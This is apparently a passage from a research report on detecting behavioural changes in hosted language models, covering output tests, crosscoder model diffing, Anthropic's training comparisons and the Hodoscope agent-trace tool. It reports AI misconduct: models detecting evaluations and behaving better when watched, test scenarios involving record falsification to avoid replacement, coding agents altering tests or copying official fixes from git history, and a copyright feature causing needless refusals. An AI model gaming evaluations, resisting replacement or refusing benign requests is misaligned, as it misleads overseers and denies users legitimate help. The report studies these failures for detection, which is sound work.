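The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that accepted much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August, intended to spread work between servers, sent many more requests to those servers by mistake. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the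 wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had far worse service than others.

A second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model writes by choosing one at a time. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and a piece of code might contain an obvious error. On 2 September, Anthropic reversed the change that caused the fault.

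The third fault came from an attempt to fix an older one. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable next token. Different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. Engineers added a temporary fix, then removed it in August 2025 after rewriting the code that had seemed to cause the problem.

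The temporary fix had been hiding another fault. This one was in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for some combinations of model and workload. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected two other models. Anthropic later switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

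Anthropic was already running benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers checked outputs by hand and tried changes on small groups before a wider release. It gives several reasons why these checks did not show the decline that users were reporting:

- Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so it could still pass a task after a fault had affected part of its answer.
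- The evaluations were noisy, meaning that their scores varied a good deal even without a fault.
- Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not suggest one cause.
- Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially when users had not submitted them as feedback.

An average score can hide the first fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude solves 80% of test questions on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the expected score falls from 80% to 79.84%. At 16%, the share in the worst hour, it falls only to 76.8%. On a test with 500 questions, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so even that 3.2-point drop would not be a clear signal. Reliably detecting the earlier drop of 0.16 points would take hundreds of thousands of questions.

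That calculation also assumes that the test questions went through the same routing as users' requests. An evaluation on a separate, correctly configured server would have shown no decline. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use.

Other baselines could have been more sensitive than an average score. Comparing each group of servers with the others would have kept healthy requests from hiding the misdirected ones. For the second fault, a good marker would have been the share of English questions answered with Thai or Chinese characters, which is normally close to zero. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Like OpenAI's sycophancy tests, it covers a problem that has already occurred.

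Users noticed first, but their reports were also hard to interpret. Anthropic could not distinguish the early complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and began investigating in late August only because they had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with that day's routing change. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September, thirty days after the first fault began.

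InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports a comparable episode in which three separate changes to the Claude Code product in March and April 2026 affected different groups of users at different times. The underlying model and the API had not changed, so someone who monitored only those would have found nothing wrong.

### Testing a hosted model from outside

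A customer who uses a model over the internet cannot inspect its weights or the machines it runs on, but can send it prompts and compare its answers with earlier ones. Answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the customer has to compare many new answers with many old ones. Statisticians call this a two-sample test, which measures how surprising the difference between two collections would be if both came from the same source.

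Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for hosted language models. The tester collects one set of answers from a reference model and another from the service, using the same prompts and settings. The method then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and records how often their tokens match. The test statistic is

D = (average match within the reference answers) + (average match within the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two sets)

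As an invented example, suppose that pairs of answers within each set match at 40% of positions. If pairs drawn from different sets also match at 40%, then D is 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.80, or zero. If they match at only 30%, D is 0.20, because answers resemble others from their own set more than those from the other set.

D is rarely exactly zero in real samples. One way to judge the result is to mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two new sets, recalculate D, and repeat this many times. This shows how large D tends to be when the answers are grouped by chance. If fewer than 1% of the random divisions produce a D as large as the real one, the tester can reject the idea that the two sources are the same, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

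Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves, including watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text, and quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save money. They used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. The test had a median sensitivity of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it was much weaker against the mildest form of quantisation.

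They then examined 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run the originals as the reference. They allowed for two common levels of numerical precision and counted a service as different only if it matched neither. Eleven of the 31 services differed. Each audit cost $1 or less.

Some differences were large. On this measure, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's original as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that would affect the answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers whose services passed every test. He did the work at Stanford, and the researchers did not share their results with any provider before publication.

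The 11 services out of 31 may have differed from Meta's weights from the day they opened, so the figure does not show that they changed over time. To look for change, a customer can compare a service's answers with its own earlier ones. This is the only choice for models such as GPT and Claude, whose developers do not publish the weights. Without the weights, customers cannot use methods such as the one in *DiFR* (2025), which takes a single answer per prompt from the service and ranks it against about 100 answers from a copy of the model on the tester's own computer.

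### Cheaper tests from one token

Frequent monitoring of many services is costly, though a single audit may be cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimated that running Gao and colleagues' test hourly on one service would cost $146 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, and that their own method would cost $0.14.

The saving comes from asking for only one token. Some services return the chosen token along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates, which contain much more information than the token itself. The researchers sent the letter "x" as the whole prompt, recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply, and repeated this ten times. They compared each candidate's average with its earlier average and used random regrouping, as above, to judge the difference. The probabilities vary slightly between identical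 requests, partly because servers process them alongside other people's requests, so repetition is still necessary.

To compare methods, they made 58 altered versions of each of five small models, with changes that ranged from barely noticeable to severe. They scored each method by the chance that it gives a higher reading to a changed model than to an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The one-token method scored 0.915, against 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test and 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions. When they altered a model by deleting weights, the one-token method worked well even with about one weight in a thousand missing, while Gao and colleagues' test needed about half to be missing.

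The low cost let the researchers check 189 services every hour for more than four months. Likely changes ranged from 0.8 a year per service at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. These figures depend on the test, since the providers did not confirm each change. The method also needs probabilities that most services do not return. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a widely used gateway to models from many providers, returned them.

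Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. Their method uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. If the model's internal scores for the two tokens differ by g, and no other token is close, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring one is

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Here T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose T is 0.001. If the two tokens are tied, g is 0 and the model chooses each half of the time. A small change to the model that moves g to 0.01 raises one token's probability to more than 99.99%. On an ordinary prompt, where g might be 1, the same change makes no visible difference because the model almost always chooses the same token before and after.

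Such prompts are easy to find. The researchers sent random inputs three times each at the lowest available temperature and kept those that produced more than one first token. On most services this took fewer than 1,500 requests. A customer can later check for a change by sending the same prompts again and comparing the mixture of first tokens. The method performed about as well as the best tests that use probabilities, at about a thirtieth of the cost of other methods that use only text. The researchers tried it on 131 services from 34 providers.

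### What a detected change means

All these tests check whether two sets of outputs come from the same source, but they don't identify the cause of a difference. New training, a different system prompt, a cheaper version of the model or new hardware can all produce a positive result, and Chauvin and Le Merrer's team did not try to distinguish between them. Gao and colleagues retrained a model on computer code and could detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia passages. The prompt that reveals a change may therefore be unrelated to the behaviour the developer meant to alter.

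The size of the statistical difference doesn't show how much the change matters, either. Among the Llama services, larger differences in output tended to go with larger differences in programming accuracy, but the relationship explained only about 39% of the variation. Two versions can give very different wrong answers and score equally badly. More sensitive tests make this problem worse because they detect more changes that no user would notice. Frequent testing also adds false alarms. An hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 88 a year on a service that never changed.

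OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between the model's launch in May 2024 and the company's account of the sycophancy episode. A good two-sample test would probably have flagged all five. The flag in April 2025 would have looked like the others, so someone would still have had to read the answers to discover that the model had begun to flatter people.

A check that finds no change can also miss a real fault. In early August 2025, when 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 were going to the wrong servers, a customer who sent ten independent requests had about an 8% chance of reaching at least one of those servers. Even then, one poor answer in ten might not have triggered a flag. In the worst hour the chance would have been about 83%, but by then many users had already noticed a problem.

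A tester can make the result easier to interpret by choosing outputs closer to the behaviour of interest. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same type of test to an agent's choice of tools. It presents standard situations, counts how often the agent chooses each tool, and compares these frequencies with a reference. A positive result at least means that the agent now acts differently in those situations, though not that the new choices are worse.

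*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name that OpenAI can redirect to a newer version. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. The researchers could tell which way the model had moved because they had decided in advance to score both kinds of behaviour. The paper criticises this and other studies of drift for not stating the smallest change they could detect, which makes it hard to know what a finding of no change would have meant.

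## Comparing two versions of a model for unnamed differences

A two-sample test can show that a model has changed, but someone still has to read the answers to find out how. Researchers have begun to automate that step. Some give two versions of a model the same prompts and have a third model describe how the answers differ. Others compare the two versions' internal activity. Both methods are forms of model diffing, and neither starts from a list of behaviours to check.

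A simpler approach measures only how far apart two models are. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) does this for 32 models, using their answers to the same 10,000 prompts.

### From paired answers to a tested description

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) describe a method that puts the differences into words. They group a large set of prompts by topic so that each comparison covers similar questions. They collect answers to every prompt from the original model and the changed one, then set aside some prompts in each group for a later test.

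For each group, OpenAI's GPT-5 reads about 20 answers from each version and writes a short description of how the two versions differ. A language model will usually come up with some difference when asked for one, and two sets of 20 answers could easily differ by chance. A cheaper model therefore tests the description on the prompts the researchers set aside. It receives the description and a single answer, without being told which version wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer matches the original version.

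If the description captures a real difference, the original version's answers should tend to get higher ratings. The researchers measure this with the AUC, the probability that a random answer from the original version gets a higher rating than a random one from the changed version. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the ratings separate the two versions perfectly.

For example, suppose three answers from the original version get ratings of 80, 60 and 40, and three from the changed version get 50, 30 and 20. The original version has the higher rating in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Six ratings in random order would produce an AUC at least this high 10% of the time, so the p-value, the probability of such a result if the description were useless, is 0.10. Pope and colleagues used between 80 and 400 ratings per description, which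 makes a high AUC much less likely to arise by chance.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

One of their comparisons involved 135 descriptions. If the two versions were identical and each description had a 5% chance of passing, about seven would pass by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the average share of accepted findings that are false (the false discovery rate).

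The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank i a limit of

(i / m) × q

where q is the false discovery rate one is willing to accept. It then finds the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and accepts that finding and every finding ranked before it. The table applies this to five invented p-values with q set to 0.05, the value that Pope and colleagues used.

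| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No | No |

The procedure accepts the second finding even though its p-value is above its own limit, because the third is within its limit. Without any correction, four findings would have passed at 0.05. The stricter Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/5, or 0.01, and would have accepted only the first. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false finding, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg allows a small share of them to miss fewer real ones. That seems sensible when someone will check the results afterwards.

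A false finding here is a description that doesn't distinguish the two versions, so the correction does not remove real but trivial differences such as the goblins.

The number of ratings determines how subtle a difference the method can detect. The smallest AUC that counts as significant is roughly

0.5 + z / √(3N)

where N is the number of ratings per description and z depends on how strict the limit is. Under the strictest limit for 135 descriptions, z is about 3.4, so the AUC has to reach about 0.68 with 120 ratings and 0.60 with 400. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many ratings.

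### Thirty-six planted personas

Pope and colleagues tested the method on differences they had planted. They compared a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model instructed to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Buddhist, a narcissist or someone interested in mathematics. They chose 36 personas concrete enough to show up in ordinary text and ran the method four times on each. For each planted persona, they counted successes using only the prompts about the other 35.

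In one example, the planted persona was a Hindu and the prompt asked whether the model would say that same-sex attraction is natural. The original model answered as an AI and cited the scientific consensus. The altered model discussed the Vedas and righteous conduct. GPT-5, which had no information about the persona, wrote that the second model answered from the standpoint of Hindu dharma.

In every run, at least one group of off-target prompts led to a description that matched the planted persona, and on average 65% of the groups did. Nearly all the others led to a description that passed the statistical test but usually mentioned a related, less specific trait. Another language model judged the matches. Two of the researchers checked 60 of its decisions and agreed with it on 83% and 77% of them, while agreeing with each other on 77%, so the 65% depends somewhat on who is judging.

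Recovery varied widely between personas. For a person who wanted to influence the world, 88% of the off-target groups gave a matching description, compared with 10% for an opponent of LGBTQ rights. The researchers think the model was reluctant to play the second role, which would have left little to find. Other personas, such as a supporter of gun rights (46%), appeared mainly when a prompt came close to the subject. Prompts about opposition to LGBTQ rights were among the best at revealing other personas. This would have been hard to guess in advance, which is a reason to use a wide range of prompts.

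This was a fairly easy test, because an instruction to play a character affects a large share of a model's answers. The flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update also appeared in ordinary conversations, so a method like this might have described it if the prompts included some from users looking for approval. Misbehaviour that occurred once in ten thousand answers would be harder to detect. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that they examine typical answers and may miss rare failures or ones that only an attacker would provoke.

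### Side effects of three real changes

The researchers then applied the method to three models modified with other people's techniques. In reasoning distillation, a smaller model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. Here, a Llama model learned from DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge editing changes particular facts by altering the model's weights directly. Unlearning is meant to remove a subject, here Harry Potter, without affecting anything else.

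The prompts came from three datasets. Persona contains statements that a model might agree with, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and BOLD contains the opening words of Wikipedia sentences. The table shows how many descriptions passed the test, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
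| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

Distillation had the broadest effects. As expected, the distilled model reasoned step by step and stayed on topic. The original also sometimes took on characters who wanted power or secrecy, while the distilled model was more likely to describe itself as an AI without personal goals and to favour human supervision. Nobody had trained for this second difference directly. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek's model had learned these habits from human feedback and that distillation transferred them along with its reasoning.

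The knowledge-editing result is the best argument for the method. Editing only ten facts raised accuracy on the new answers from 36% to 98%, a success by the usual measure. A standard test with yes-or-no answers to the Persona statements showed almost no change. In free text, however, the edited model often digressed to Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and it presented entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits gave Tirana, the Albanian capital, as the place where a man was living when he died, and another used Tajikistan in the same way. The content of a few edits had apparently spread to unrelated answers.

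The summary of the edited model's behaviour also mentions a greater willingness to justify harm and deception. This would be much more serious than an interest in Albania, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A description usually combines several differences and can pass the blind test because of just one. GPT-5 wrote the summary from the descriptions that had passed, and the researchers did not test the summary's themes separately. A developer would need to measure willingness to deceive on its own before drawing any conclusion.

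The method found almost no differences after unlearning on two of the three prompt sets, although the researchers used 400 ratings per description for unlearning, more than for either of the other changes. This suggests that the method does not produce false differences when there are few real ones. On BOLD, the changed model more often left blanks or got facts wrong when completing sentences about people. The effect was mild, with an average AUC of 0.59. If the researchers had used only the Persona prompts, they would have concluded that unlearning had no side effects.

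The method is cheap enough to repeat for every release. Fees for the models that wrote and tested the descriptions were about $0.09 per description, or roughly $18 for all 200 descriptions for one change.

### Features and a shared dictionary

Comparing answers reveals only the differences that the prompts bring out. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads each token. A feature is a direction in the space of these numbers, meaning a combination of them that becomes stronger when a certain concept is present. There are more concepts than numbers, so a single number rarely has one clear meaning.

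Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each list of activations from only a few of them. For example, it might rebuild the activations for one word as three parts "legal language" and one part "refusal". People or other models then label each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly.

A crosscoder extends this to two models by learning one dictionary for both. Each feature gets a direction in model A and a direction in model B, and the lengths of the two show how much each model relies on it:

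R = length in A / (length in A + length in B)

A feature with equal lengths has an R of 0.5 and belongs to both models. If the lengths are 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.9 and the feature belongs mostly to A. Training favours shared features because a feature that helps to rebuild both models' activations reduces the total error more. But finding differences depends on the features that belong to only one model.

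Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, changed the design to correct for this. They divide the dictionary in advance into features for A alone, features for B alone, and shared features. The crosscoder has to rebuild each model's activations using only that model's own features and the shared ones, so a feature reserved for A has a length of exactly zero in B. With an ordinary crosscoder, the 500 features that leaned most towards one of the models they studied had an average R of only 0.89.

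Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the new design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. It recovered more of the 102 than the earlier designs did, but it generally also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive. They consider this acceptable because missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a false one. That argument holds only if somebody has time to investigate every feature the design flags.

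Reserving a feature for one model doesn't prove that the other lacks it, so the researchers checked this separately. They trained a simple translation from A's activations to B's without using the crosscoder. They then steered both models by strengthening the feature's direction in A and the translated direction in B while the models wrote. If both models' behaviour changed in the same way, the feature was not exclusive. Another language model rated the similarity from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked 25 of its ratings by hand. By this measure, the reserved features were more often exclusive than the best candidates from an ordinary crosscoder.

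### What the crosscoder found

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chat.

Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made it write propaganda, while weakening the feature led to a more truthful answer. Narrower features covered Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. Strengthening either feature had almost no effect on the other model.

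GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model decline to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then usually made up the requested text instead of reproducing it.

This copyright feature is the strongest evidence that the method can find something unexpected. The researchers already suspected the political features because of earlier work, but they had not known about this difference. They also suggest that model diffing could have caught GPT-4o's flattery before release, but they did not test this, and there are reasons to doubt it.

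These comparisons involved models from different developers, so the baseline was another model rather than an earlier version of the same system. In early experiments on a model and its retrained version, Jiralerspong and Bricken found it harder to isolate the features that had changed. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes one way such comparisons can go wrong. A crosscoder may represent a concept with one feature in the retrained model and a combination of several in the original, and then label the concept as new even though both models have it.

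*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, adds that a feature's direction can rotate during retraining, and that current methods cannot distinguish this from the appearance of a new feature. Even a new feature may have no effect on what the model does. Steering helps researchers check for an effect, but a feature that changes behaviour when they artificially strengthen it may still do little in normal use.

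The results also vary from one training run to the next. Across five crosscoders with different settings or random starting points, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, American exceptionalism four times, and the narrower Chinese features two or three times. A developer who trains only one crosscoder could therefore miss a real difference by chance.

Other designs may suit successive versions of one model better. A report in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication for research by Anthropic and others, describes tracking features through the stages of retraining. In a test on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, the method isolated features connected with the planted behaviour. It requires both versions of the model and the retraining data, so a developer could use it but an outside customer could not. *Delta-Crosscoder*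 (2026) describes another variant, intended for retraining on a narrow subject.

### Anthropic's comparisons during training

Anthropic has used a simpler internal comparison on models it was about to release. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot of the model and checked that it also worked on other snapshots. They then looked for the features whose activity changed most between an early snapshot and the final model. The comparison covered the later part of training, when developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text.

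The most notable increases occurred on prompts designed to tempt the model into bad behaviour, for example by giving it a chance to falsify records that would decide whether it was replaced. On one set of these prompts, a feature that Anthropic labelled "fake or suspicious content" increased the most. Features for fictional content and machine-generated text also rose on some sets. The model seemed increasingly to represent the scenarios as artificial.

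On that first set, the researchers measured activity only while the model was reading the prompt. The final model often wrote that it suspected a test, so features active during its answer might only have reflected those words. The researchers also used two comparison sets, ordinary documents and everyday chat questions. The features hardly changed on the documents but changed a good deal on the chat questions, mostly in ways connected with the format of a conversation.

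To see whether such features affected behaviour, Anthropic weakened them and repeated the tests. The unaltered model misbehaved on none of 100 tempting prompts and said on over 80% of them that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic tried the four features from the comparison and ten other directions it associated with tests or fiction. Weakening some of these raised the rate of misbehaviour to as much as 8–9%, but for most the rate stayed at zero or rose to 1–5%. Weakening ten randomly chosen features produced no misbehaviour. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts when unaltered.

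Test scores therefore improved partly because the model recognised tests, though the comparison with Sonnet 4 suggests that this was not the only reason. A list-based check would have recorded zero misbehaviour and nothing else. However, Anthropic already knew that the model had begun to mention tests more often, so the internal comparison mainly confirmed and extended what people had noticed in its answers.

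Anthropic also compared the models' logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. To make differences easier to see, it exaggerated them:

amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

Setting α to 0 gives the new model, and setting it to 1 doubles the change from the old one. Suppose a token has only one serious competitor, with a logit of 0 in both models, and the token's own logit rises from −6 to −4. Its probability rises from about 0.25% to 1.8%, which a tester could easily miss in a small sample. Setting α to 1 raises the logit to −2 and the probability to about 12%.

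The amplified Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often and earlier in its answers. It was also blunter, sometimes offering users a "reality check". Anthropic attributes the bluntness to training against flattery and takes it as a sign that more such training might make the model rude. An amplified model can help researchers notice a tendency while it is still slight, but its exaggerated answers do not show how often the real model behaves that way.

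In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports a similar comparison, which it calls "unsupervised model diffing". Researchers inspected the ten features that had increased most on each of several sets of prompts. On scenarios involving blackmail, financial crime and research sabotage, a feature for storytelling rose, while several features related to harmful content fell. Anthropic says the significance of these trends is unclear, but mentions that the model may have increasingly treated the scenarios as stories with little at stake. If so, its good behaviour in them would be weaker evidence about what it would do in a real company.

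Anthropic also tracked selected features in Opus 4.5, including some for deception and for awareness of tests, and saw no substantial increase in either during the training it sampled. This second check is closer to a list, since someone had to select the features, but it was easier to interpret because the researchers knew what they were looking for. Later, in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that tests and real use appeared largely distinguishable in the model's internal activity, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

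### Whether the complicated methods are worth it

Methods that compare answers are much simpler to run than those that need a dictionary of features. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the extra work adds in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Their simple method has a language model list the differences between each pair of answers, group similar ones, and summarise each group in a sentence. The more complex method feeds both models' answers to a third model that has a sparse autoencoder, and looks for features that one set of answers activates more often than the other.

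To compare the results, the researchers first had to decide what makes a good description of a difference. Their criteria were that it should hold for new prompts, be interesting, and be neither too narrow nor too vague. For example, "uses the vertical bar more often" is too narrow to be much use, and "produces better responses" is too vague.

For the first criterion they used two measures. Frequency is the share of new prompts on which the behaviour appears. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the description identifies the right model. Earlier work had combined the two into one number, which can mislead. Suppose one description applies to 3.4% of prompts and is always right, while another applies to every prompt and is right 51.7% of the time. Subtracting the wrong cases from the right ones gives both a score of 3.4 points, although the first is a reliable sign of rare behaviour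 and the second is barely better than chance.

The first of these descriptions resembles a real result from Kempf and colleagues, who examined a Qwen model that other researchers had retrained on risky financial advice. The retraining had made the model give harmful advice more generally. On 500 new prompts, the description of this harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 prompts. Both methods revealed the problem, but only the simple one also revealed that the model's average answer had shortened from 496 tokens to 68.

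The researchers also compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both methods found changes in style that Google had not documented. The share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The simple method detected that the newer version used tables to organise information, while the feature-based one detected more vertical bars and hyphens.

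The two methods did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interest, and the simple one gave broader descriptions. The simple method looks like the better place to start for anyone who can see only a model's answers. The feature-based method may still be useful for detecting small changes in wording or format.

Both methods in this comparison worked from the text of the answers, so it does not settle the value of crosscoders or of Anthropic's internal comparisons. In a third case, Kempf and colleagues tested a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Neither method found this. Both reported that the answers had become shorter and worse, which was true but a side effect of the training. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model any occasion to reveal its assumption, and even those seldom brought it out. Kempf and colleagues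 think that access to the model's internal activity could plausibly have exposed the assumption, although they did not try this.

Comparing token probabilities might help in such cases without requiring a dictionary of features. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that small shifts in logits can show what a model was retrained on, even on unrelated text. But when Kempf and colleagues used a related method to look for the tokens on which two versions of Gemini differed most, they found mainly formatting differences.

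### Sorting the important differences from the rest

Jiralerspong and Bricken found that most of the features their crosscoder marked as exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. They used automatically written labels to pick out the features that sounded concerning, then tested those by steering. This makes the work manageable but brings back some of the weakness of a list, because a dangerous feature with a dull or mistaken label would be dropped before anyone examined its effect.

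Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate how interesting each description was, rather than how dangerous. The goblins would probably have scored high, but a slight increase in security flaws in a model's code might have looked like an ordinary difference in programming style.

Pope and colleagues suggest using their descriptions to decide where to run more specific tests. For the edited Llama model, that would mean testing whether it had become more willing to deceive, using enough questions to measure the change and deciding beforehand how large an increase would matter.

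## Comparing what agents do: the Hodoscope study

An agent's final answer can look the same whether it did the work or copied it, so telling the difference requires comparing what agents did along the way. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that finds actions that are unusually common in one group of runs and shows them to a person, who decides whether they matter.

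### A judge that missed the copying

SWE-bench is a benchmark in which agents fix known bugs in real software projects. Programmers had already fixed these bugs, and some versions of the benchmark left the official fix in the project's version history. An agent could open the history with the command "git log", find the fix and copy it.

Zhong and colleagues showed one such command to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step", but recognised the problem immediately once the researchers explained that some agents used the history to retrieve the official fix. Similarly, laboratories missed THG until they knew its structure.

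This case involved one action and one judge, so it does not show how often automated judges miss copying. The first verdict is understandable, because programmers also have good reasons to read a project's history.

Two existing tools, Docent and Inspect Scout, search records of agents' runs for a behaviour an investigator describes. Zhong and colleagues wanted to help with the earlier step of deciding what to search for, which they call "unsupervised monitoring". Their software does not predict whether an action is misbehaviour.

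### From actions to a map

Hodoscope splits each run into actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A language model then summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its apparent purpose. The summary leaves out file and project names, so agents that do the same thing in different projects should get almost the same summary. For example, a search for a particular function in the code of Django, a web framework, is summarised as a search for a function definition.

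Another model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, and summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard technique called t-SNE uses these lists to place every action on a flat map, where similar actions tend to be close together. The software then estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. Each group's density adds up to 1 over the whole map, so a group with 26,000 actions can be compared with one that has 7,000.

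With K groups, the density difference at a point p is

Δ(p) = f(p) − [f₁(p) + f₂(p) + … + f₍K−1₎(p)] / (K − 1)

where f is the density of the group under examination and the other terms are the densities of the remaining groups.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer is comparing one model with three others. In the part of the map where agents run tests, the model's density is 0.30 and the others have densities of 0.28, 0.33 and 0.29. Their average is also 0.30, so the difference is zero, even though this part of the map is busy. Where agents read the project's history, the model's density is 0.20 and the others have densities of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02, so the difference from their average is 0.18. Hodoscope colours that area red, and the reviewer can click on individual points to read the original commands.

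The comparison can work even when the summary doesn't sound suspicious. A language model might describe reading the history as an ordinary attempt to understand the code, but an agent that read the history ten times as often as the others would still stand out.

The software can also suggest an order for reading a group's actions. After the first action, it scores each remaining one by multiplying a weight, which rises with the density difference, by the distance to the nearest action already on the list. The action with the highest score comes next. An action with a weight of 0.4 at a distance of 1.0 scores 0.4, so it comes before one with a weight of 1.0 at a distance of 0.2, which scores 0.2. The reviewer therefore sees a different kind of action instead of a near copy of one already listed. The whole process cost about $35 for one set of 11,855 actions.

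### Three test cases

The researchers tried Hodoscope on about 63,000 actions from three benchmarks. To measure its efficiency, they wrote fixed rules that identified clear misbehaviour and recorded the rank of the first such action in the reading order. The table gives the average rank over ten trials, each with a random half of the actions.

| Benchmark | Group examined | Compared with | Misbehaving actions in the group | Rank with Hodoscope | Rank in random order |
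|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 (940 actions) | 14 other models (17,563) | 163 (17.3%) | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks (26,375) | GPT-5 on the original tasks (6,966) | 297 (1.1%) | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder-V1 (4,006) | Four other models (7,853) | 132 (3.3%) | 3 | 29 |

Of the problems the study found, only the one in Commit0 was new. ImpossibleBench consists of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, and two of the three researchers had helped to create it. The researchers found separate clusters on the map for several ways of cheating, such as changing what a test expects and adding code that handles the test as a special case. The SWE-bench problem was the copying described above, which others had already reported for iQuest-Coder-V1, though Zhong and colleagues describe their own search for it as blind.

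In each case, the researchers needed less than ten minutes and opened at most 12 actions. They had built the tool and knew a good deal about how agents cheat, so other reviewers might take longer.

### The flaw in Commit0

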